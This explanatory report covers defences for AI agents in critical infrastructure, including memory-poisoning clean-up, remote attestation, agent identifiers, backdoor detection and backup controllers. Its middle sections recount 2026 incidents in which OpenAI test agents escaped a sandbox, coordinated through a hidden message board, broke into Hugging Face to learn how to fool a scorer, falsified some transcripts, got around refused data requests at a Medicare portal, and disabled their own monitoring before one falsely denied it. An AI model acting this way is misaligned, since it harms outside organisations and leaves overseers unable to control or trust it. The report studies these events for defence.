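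The correction shifts the activations towards the normal reference and has the model write its response again. The shift is larger when the activations are further from normal. At a distance of 0.20, for example, the correction moves them about a third of the way to the reference.

This may work less well on business documents. The test questions covered general knowledge, and the model may have learned many of the right answers in training. It could recover Tolkien's real birthplace from training, but not the weight of a particular container or a carrier's bank account. The correction also leaves the false record in the agent's memory.

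The operator therefore needs to clean the memory too, because an agent that behaves normally after a restart may still be compromised. *Zombie Agents* (2026) notes that once an agent has stored malicious text, later filters tend to miss it because it comes from the agent's own trusted records. The text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of an administrative document that describes a fraudulent login page as standard procedure, which the agent then stores as company policy. The paper's benchmark tests whether such an entry affects the agent's answers in a later session.

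Yan and colleagues tested a more complete clean-up. Their system, PropGuard, keeps a record of every agent's messages, memory and tool results in each round. After a run, it proceeds as follows:

1. A small neural network gives each response a risk score.
2. A language model starts from the riskiest responses and follows the connections between agents to find others that may be affected.
3. The system decides which of these are harmful and traces them back to the earliest ones, where the harm entered the team.
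4. It repairs each source by suppressing the instruction, cleaning the memory or obtaining the tool's result again.
5. It reruns every later step that depended on a source, in the original order.

Without a defence, between 25% and 52% of attacks on a chain of agents succeeded, depending on the type of attack and the task. PropGuard reduced this to between 6% and 16%. Results were similar for agents arranged in a tree. The attacks targeted only the working agents and not the model that inspected them, which reads the same malicious text and could also be hijacked.

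PropGuard cleans only the memory entries it identifies as harmful. If the operator can't tell which entries are false, discarding everything the agent has stored since it read the first malicious document would be safer, but the agent would also lose legitimate information. None of these studies tested that option.

They also didn't test how to undo actions outside the team. A system can rerun a calculation, but replaying messages can't recall a payment or a released shipment. To undo those actions, the operator needs a record of which documents each booking, payment and customs form relied on. Staff then have to check the affected ones against the original documents and contact the companies involved.

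## Remote attestation: proving that an agent runs the approved software

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of what software it is running. This is useful after an agent has been hijacked, because cleaning the agent's memory doesn't help if the attacker has also replaced part of its software. It also helps a company that relies on another company's agent and can't inspect the machine the agent runs on. Attestation is good at revealing replaced software, but it can't show that the approved software is harmless or that nobody has fed the agent false information.

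### How a machine proves what it is running

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, set out the general scheme for remote attestation in January 2023. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. The relying party is the system that must decide whether to trust it, such as a controller that has received a command. The verifier examines the attester's evidence and reports to the relying party. One of the document's examples is critical infrastructure, where equipment on a power grid or in a chemical plant would accept commands only from devices that had passed verification. The document defines roles and terms but no message format, so two products that follow it may be unable to work together.

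The machine measures its software by hashing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

Measurement starts when the machine boots. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system can do the same for applications. Because each layer measures the next before running it, altered software cannot falsify its own measurement. No earlier layer measures the read-only code, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

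Many machines keep the results in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. The chip combines each new measurement with what the register already holds:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Malicious software that loads later can add measurements, but it can't restore the earlier value.

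When a relying party wants proof, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip signs the register values and the nonce with a key that never leaves it.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. The verifier sends a signed result to the relying party, which decides whether to accept the command.

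Without the nonce, an attacker could record good evidence before altering the machine and replay it afterwards, as Stuxnet did with sensor readings.

### Trusted execution environments

A TPM records which software the machine started but doesn't protect that software afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that isolates running code from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and the cloud provider's software. Server versions usually encrypt the area's memory. The hardware can also sign evidence of which code was loaded there.

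In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the delay and expense of remote attestation for a chatbot agent on Amazon's cloud. They ran the agent and a safety filter in a trusted execution environment so that users could confirm the filter had run. Generating responses and running the filter took 25–38% longer than on an unprotected machine. Producing the evidence added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. The protected machine cost about 18 times as much as a basic one that could run the agent, but still only 19 cents an hour.

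The check caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter's code, the response or the evidence. But a valid proof shows only that the filter ran, and one of the two filters missed 46% of unsafe content in tests. The evidence also didn't cover the developer's own agent, which loaded after the measurement. A relying party therefore needs to know which components a proof covers.

### A port agent with a replaced tool

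Suppose a language-model agent assigns ships to berths and sends its plan to the system that directs the cranes. The port would want to hash at least these components:

| Component | What the hash covers | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Code that starts the machine | Malicious code that survives reinstallation |
| Container | The agent's program and the libraries packaged with it | An altered library |
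| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | A substituted or retrained model |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | An added instruction to favour one shipping line |
| Tools | Programs the agent calls to check tides or reserve berths | A tide checker that gives false depths |

An attacker has replaced the tide checker with a version that adds a metre to the reported depth at one berth. The agent still has the same key, model and prompt, so it passes an identity check. It assigns a heavily loaded ship to that berth and asks the crane system to accept the plan.

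The crane system's gateway requests evidence and passes on a nonce from the verifier. The agent's machine hashed the new tide checker when it loaded it, so the chip signs a register value that includes the wrong measurement. The signature and nonce are valid, but the register value differs from the approved one. The verifier then checks the machine's log of individual measurements and finds that only the tide checker's entry doesn't match the approved value. Editing the log wouldn't help the attacker, because the verifier recalculates the register value from the log and compares it with the signed one.

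The gateway refuses the plan and a human scheduler takes over. Staff can reinstall the approved tool, but they also need to find out how the attacker replaced it and recheck any earlier plans that used the attacker's version.

This works only if the list of approved values is current and secure. Every legitimate update changes a hash, so a port that updates a tool without updating the list will lock out a healthy agent. An attacker who can edit the list can approve the malicious tool. If the tide checker gets its data from another company's server, the port can hash only the program that contacts the server, so the server would need to provide its own evidence.

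Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this kind of attack on simulated organisations whose agents ran on five different language models. The results depended heavily on what the attacker replaced:

| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool replaced | 81% | 100% |
| Model replaced | 0% | 100% |
| System prompt altered | 27% | 100% |
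| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The figure without attestation was high because the models themselves refused many of the poisoned tool's instructions. No model could detect its own replacement, because the substitute did the task in its place.

The prototype recognised an approved tool by its name in the program, not by a hash of its code, so an attacker who kept the name and changed the code could probably have bypassed the check. The prototype also accepted the machine's own report of what it was running, without a security chip to verify it. That helps explain why all the checks on a request together took only 174 microseconds.

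### Omega and the cost of measuring a model

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a more complete system called Omega. It runs many agents in one trusted execution environment that extends to the graphics processor running the language model. Its attestation evidence covers the platform, the graphics processor, the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights, and each request and its result.

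Hashing all of this for every request would be slow. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. Omega therefore stores the measurements of components that rarely change and takes new ones only for the rest. The first request would need almost 26 seconds of attestation and later ones about 0.2 seconds. Berth planning can tolerate these delays, but a relay that must trip a breaker within a fraction of a second can't. Fast controllers would have to rely on evidence collected before the command arrives.

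Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that if a user accepts Omega's evidence, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the underlying hardware attestation works. The published times come from a prototype that lacked the design's measured start-up and its hardware barriers between agents and the software that supervises them.

### Tying the evidence to an action

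An agent's log may record that it approved a plan, but an attacker may have replaced the software that writes the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes having the security chip sign a hash of the action's outcome together with the nonce and the software measurements. An investigator can then check which software state the outcome was signed with.

Sokolov tested four cases on a simulated TPM. The verifier accepted the unaltered case and rejected the other three: a substituted model measurement, an old signature replayed in response to a new nonce, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. The test confirms that the procedure works, but it does not show whether a real chip would resist attack.

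The signature also doesn't let an investigator reproduce the decision, because a language model that picks its words partly at random may give a different answer when rerun on the same input. For the port, the evidence would show which software produced a berth plan, but staff would still have to judge whether the plan was reasonable.

### Persistent identifiers for agents

Attestation shows what an agent is running but not who is responsible for it. In May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that critical infrastructure operators require an identifier from every outside agent that contacts their systems. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) list three minimum elements:

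- a persistent identifier for each running agent, ideally one that others can verify cryptographically
- a description of the agent, such as its model, its permissions and the organisation responsible for it
- a registry that issues identifiers, confirms that they are valid and revokes them

In their hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts requesting the patient's old insurance records. The agent's identifier lists claims submission as its only permission, so the insurer blocks the agent, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital. The hospital finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The identifier gave the insurer a stated limit to compare with the agent's behaviour and a contact at the hospital, but it didn't reveal the hijacking by itself.

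Mittelsteadt and colleagues state that an identifier can't show whether an agent has been compromised. Most attackers who run their own agents won't give them identifiers, and others may steal identifiers or change them often. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look like a human user. The scheme also needs many participants, and several incompatible formats are already competing. The proposal starts with healthcare and finance, where agents from different organisations are likely to interact soonest. Sectors that depend on physical processes and old control systems will probably adopt agents later.

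Many organisations would first have to stop sharing credentials among agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. The paper also points out that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it in many places at once, so only a link to particular hardware can make an identifier unique.

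Nguyen and Husain's design combines the two kinds of evidence. An agent's identity token can list its approved model, tools and prompt, and each request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is running now. A port could use this to check a shipping line's agent as well as its own.

### What a matching hash can't show

Attestation made no difference to prompt injection in Nguyen and Husain's tests, because an injected document does not change any approved hash. Omega also hashes the agent's inputs, but a new document, such as a shipping manifest, has no approved hash to compare against. The input hashes therefore can't flag an injection, though they could help investigators establish which document misled the agent.

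Evidence can also be out of date. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that it may sign measurements it took long before. The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. If the port's agent starts on Monday and an attacker alters a tool in its memory on Tuesday, Wednesday's evidence may still contain Monday's hash. Measuring again every ten minutes would leave a change undetected for about five minutes on average, provided the attacker hadn't also altered the measuring software.

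*RFC 9334* describes how attestation can help respond to compromise as well as detect it. A protected timer restarts the machine into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the machine is healthy. This defeats malware that blocks restarts and updates. But suddenly restarting a machine that controls a crane or a chemical plant could be dangerous, so a fallback would have to take control first.

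Older PLCs are harder to attest because many have no protected key with which to sign evidence, and plants often keep controllers for decades. An operator can install a newer gateway that checks every machine sending commands to the controller. But the gateway can't show what the controller is running, so it would not have exposed Stuxnet.

### Physical attacks on trusted environments

Someone who can open the computer may be able to forge the evidence. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its circuit board and recorded the encrypted data. The encryption always turned the same data at the same memory address into the same coded text. The researchers used these repeats to work out secret values inside the protected area, including a key that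 Intel machines use for attestation.

With that key, an attacker can sign evidence for software that runs without protection, and the verifier will accept it. The researchers also showed they could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. The same autumn, researchers led by KU Leuven published Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing about $50 against Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory.

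Both attacks need physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats their products are meant to resist, as does Omega. This exclusion may be reasonable for a server in a well-guarded control centre, but it is less so for a gateway in an unattended substation, or for a cloud server if the operator is worried about the cloud company's own staff. As a precaution, Birkholz and colleagues mention accepting evidence only from specific devices that the operator owns or knows to be in a secure place, instead of from every device a manufacturer has made. A key stolen from some other server would then be useless.

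### AEGIS: attesting behaviour

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to detect hijacked agents by attesting what an agent does. Their system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared supercomputers. Before an agent starts, its user or administrator declares which files, network addresses and programs it may use and how much data it may send. Software in the operating system's kernel records the agent's actions and signs a report every second. A central verifier compares the reports with the declared limits and looks for agents that pass data to one another through shared files. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, cuts off its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends its job and revokes its credentials.

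Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in shared data and two agents cooperating to leak a file. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials, typically after half a second. This delay mostly reflects the reporting interval, because the attacks began halfway through it. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which is enough to leak a password or secret key but only a small part of a typical dataset.

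AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 normal actions, but that is a small sample. Even if each action had a 7% chance of causing a false alarm, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 42 actions. The monitoring used little processing power overall, although it slowed file reading by 28% in a test that only read files.

The signature makes a report harder to forge, but the report is still based on a behavioural check, with the usual weaknesses. AEGIS can't detect a harmful action that the declared limits allow, and an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify the reports. At the port, AEGIS would catch an agent that sent cargo lists to an unknown server, but it would probably miss one that used its normal tool to assign a ship to a berth that was too shallow, because the files, programs and addresses would all be permitted. Stopping that assignment requires an action gate with its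 own depth data.

### When the approved model has a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, then does what the attacker wants. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as Omega's protection against model backdoors. Attestation stops someone from swapping in a backdoored model after approval, but it can't help if the approved model already contained the backdoor.

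An attacker may not need much access to plant a backdoor in a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the models write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant.

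Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing can't always find a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their constructions hides a digital signature in the input. Suppose a supplier sells the port a model that takes a list of measurements and decides whether a container needs inspection. The supplier adds a hidden step that treats the last few digits of the measurements as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision.

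The supplier has the signing key and can make any container pass by slightly changing those last digits. However many tests the port runs, it would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing one such input doesn't help anyone make another.

This proof assumes that the port can only query the model. An expert who examined the model's internals might notice the signature check. For some simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. Training these models begins by drawing random numbers, and a malicious trainer draws them from a subtly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard for any efficient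 program. This second result doesn't cover the large language models that agents use, and it requires the attacker to control the randomness in training.

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that attackers use them. Backdoors planted by ordinary training often leave traces that scanners look for. BAIT, a scanner that Shen, Cheng and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. A backdoored model has learned that response as a unit, so it tends to produce the rest when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries many possible first words and flags a model that continues from one of them with unusual confidence. In the researchers' tests on 153 language models, it outperformed five earlier methods.

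*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes another approach. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests whether any fragment changes the model's output and internal activity as a trigger would. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so operators can't use it on most commercial models they access over the internet.

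Both scanners work best when the trigger produces a particular text. A backdoor that made the port's agent overstate a depth by a metre would produce a different answer for each ship, so both scanners might miss it. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence about a model, but it doesn't justify removing the action gate, which can block a dangerous berth plan even if no one has found the trigger.

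## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: detection, halting and notification

OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 show how long trusted agents can act against their operator's wishes before anyone notices. No outsider hijacked the agents, and they damaged no physical plant. They were running the software OpenAI had given them, so remote attestation would not have raised an alarm.

The agents in the two best-documented incidents were taking internal tests without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models. In its technical report on the first incident, OpenAI says the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. The incidents are therefore better evidence about detection and response than about how often deployed agents misbehave.

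### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which requires them to find and exploit software flaws. The test computers had no direct internet access, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then used login credentials left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

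| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents in the package service, which becomes an improvised message board |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the service fails under the agents' activity, staff find that agents have gained administrator rights |
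| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents obtain credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, then run commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
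| 19 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The test had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to be isolated from one another.

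Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack, so having them vote on one another's conduct, as robot swarms do, would not have stopped it.

### Alarms that did not stop the attack

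OpenAI had at least three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June the on-call staff correctly identified the message board and the test behind it, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found a serious break-in and took the service offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages between agents were. Agents were on the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

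The detector worked on 27 June, so a better detection rate would not have helped. Judging the alarm was harder, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and staff could easily mistake an attack on the wrong target for part of the test.

Hugging Face took more than two days to stop the intrusion, counting from the first theft of credentials early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detector that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack and that nobody escalated or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

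OpenAI's alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, was triggered by unusual activity on its own systems rather than by the break-in itself. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's internet address and an outside account used by the agents also appeared in both companies' investigations. Neither company had made the connection from its own records alone.

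### What the logs could prove

Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that these came from logs on an outside computer the agents had used as a base. Staff retrieved the logs while fighting the intrusion and matched them with the company's own records.

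The agents had encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the material with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. A grid or port operator might have the same difficulty, and would also have good reason to keep stolen passwords and plant details off an outside company's servers.

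The logs showed what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable either. Some agents found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7%. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may refer to different records, and checking OpenAI's report was outside the investigators' remit.

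OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response from it. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

### Containing the agents

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first steps to stop the test. Within three hours of the alarm, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. An agent might have been able to use those credentials to interfere with the next alarm.

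In the first hours of 20 July, after the test was stopped, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had taken over. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

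The agents that set off the alarm on 19 July ran on a different model from those that attacked Hugging Face, but they had found key material and code that the earlier agents left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator rights. If an operator replaces a misbehaving agent without cleaning up the systems it used, the new agent may continue what the old one was doing.

### The Medicare portal

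In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the agent's requests for some of the data were refused, it found a way around the restrictions.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the notification from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

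| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

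Services Australia did not notice the breach on its own. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister ordered an investigation into why government systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a search through records of billions of past runs.

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. That finding is weak reassurance if the logs may be incomplete, but the government had a stronger reason not to worry, because the portal held only aggregated statistics and no patient records.

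OpenAI reported the breach 29 days after documenting it. The company explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Its email then sat for almost 36 hours in a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agent identifiers proposed for critical infrastructure would give each side a named contact, but somebody would still have to notice the intrusion.

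OpenAI has since become faster at reporting incidents. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

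Australia plans to make such reports compulsory. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a time limit for reporting, but has not made clear how long companies will have. It expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a company that searched its old logs thoroughly would mostly find evidence that could be used against it.

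### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggested the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

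The denial shows why an operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A monitor can't record what happens while it is switched off, but a separate system can record who changed the monitor's settings. Giving the agent no permission to change those settings is safer still. A grid agent might reasonably silence a faulty alarm during maintenance, so the operator should require it to ask a person for approval first.

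### Faster alarms and a central halt

In its August report, OpenAI announced wider use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers.

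This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it knowing about the attack, and an early alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

Despite the August changes, OpenAI had another lapse when a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

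The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order. In July, OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test five and a half hours after the alarm, so a faster switch would have helped little unless someone had also decided sooner to use it. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop programs that the model has already started on other machines. At Hugging Face, agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds, and staff would still have had to find and remove it.

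### Halting an agent that controls a physical process

The safe state for a training job is off. Its operator can save the model, stop the computers and resume days later from the same point. The pause delays training and costs money, but nothing outside the data centre depends on the model's next output.

A grid has no equivalent, because generation has to match demand at every moment. Suppose an agent is raising the output of several power stations to match evening demand, which is growing by 10 megawatts a minute. If the operator halts the agent and the stations keep their last settings, the shortfall is about 6 megawatts after 35 seconds and 100 megawatts after ten minutes. Local controls on the generators respond when the frequency falls, but the generators' reserves are limited. If those run out, the grid has to disconnect customers.

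A ship also keeps moving when its autopilot stops. At 15 knots it covers about 270 metres in 35 seconds, which could take it out of a narrow channel. If the agent stops mid-turn and the rudder stays where it is, the ship keeps turning. Cutting the engine doesn't solve the problem, because a large ship takes a long time to stop and steers poorly without power.

False alarms are also more disruptive in a physical plant. The utility with 200 agents in the earlier example would see about two false alarms a day. If staff had to halt an agent whenever they couldn't clear an alarm within 30 minutes, they might interrupt a healthy controller several times a week. OpenAI can tolerate interruptions to a test more easily than a utility can tolerate them at a substation.

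A halt order from a central switch may have difficulty reaching an agent on a ship with a poor satellite link. An attacker who can forge the order could stop every controller on a grid at once, without compromising any of them. The operator should authenticate halt orders and limit how many controllers one order can stop. Before giving an order, the operator also needs a replacement controller or trained crew ready to take over.

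## Backup controllers that take over automatically

A replacement controller can take over fastest if it is already running beside the main one. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a capable but untrusted controller operates the process while a simple, verified backup runs alongside. A monitor switches to the backup before the process reaches a state from which the backup could not return it to safe operation.

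*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the design for industrial computers. It was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers and update old ones without endangering the plant, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Engineers now use the term run-time assurance for designs like this, which check a system while it operates instead of relying only on proof beforehand.

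Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. If a fast program is too complex to verify, a computer can still use it safely by checking that its output is in order and running a slow, verified program if it isn't. A control command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one, but the monitor can check whether it would leave the process in a state the backup can handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software is meant to stay within the range that a second controller can manage. The second controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747.

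### The recoverable region and the switching rule

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the backup, taking over in that state, can keep the process within its limits from then on. Some admissible states aren't recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time to avoid it.

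Let *A* be the set of admissible states, *R* the set of recoverable ones and *T* the time between checks. At each check, the monitor lets the main controller's command *u* through only if both of these hold:

- every state the process could reach under *u* before the next check is in *A*
- every state it could be in at the next check is in *R*

If the process starts in *R*, it never breaks a limit, because either the command passes the check and the process is still in *R* at the next one, or the command fails and the backup takes over from a state in *R*. The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so it also holds if an attacker controls them.

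### A tank with a 10 m limit

Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 m. The level rises by at most 0.2 m a minute, the monitor checks it every minute, and the backup needs three minutes to stop the rise. The level could therefore rise another 0.6 m after a switch, so the tank is recoverable up to 9.4 m. If the monitor leaves the main controller in charge for one more minute, the level could rise 0.2 m before the next check, so it must now be no higher than 9.2 m. The sensor can read 0.1 m too low, so the monitor must switch when the reading reaches 9.1 m:

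switching level = limit − sensor error − fastest rise × (time between checks + time the backup needs)

= 10 − 0.1 − 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 9.1 m

If the main controller also has to keep the level above 7 m to maintain water pressure, it has a working range of 2.1 m. Slower or less accurate equipment narrows that range.

| Equipment | Switching level | Room above 7 m |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.1 m | 2.1 m |
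| Sensor can err by 0.5 m | 8.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Monitor checks every five minutes | 8.3 m | 1.3 m |
| Backup needs ten minutes | 7.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Backup needs ten minutes and sensor can err by 0.5 m | 7.3 m | 0.3 m |

This rule assumes that the main controller always fills the tank as fast as possible. A monitor that also checks the proposed command can be less strict. If the command would hold the level steady for the next minute, the monitor can allow it up to a reading of 9.3 m.

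### Automatic recovery on fighter jets

In the best-known system in service, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path an F-16 would follow if the backup took over. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

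In tests that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

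Its designers worked almost as hard on avoiding unnecessary pull-ups. They had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

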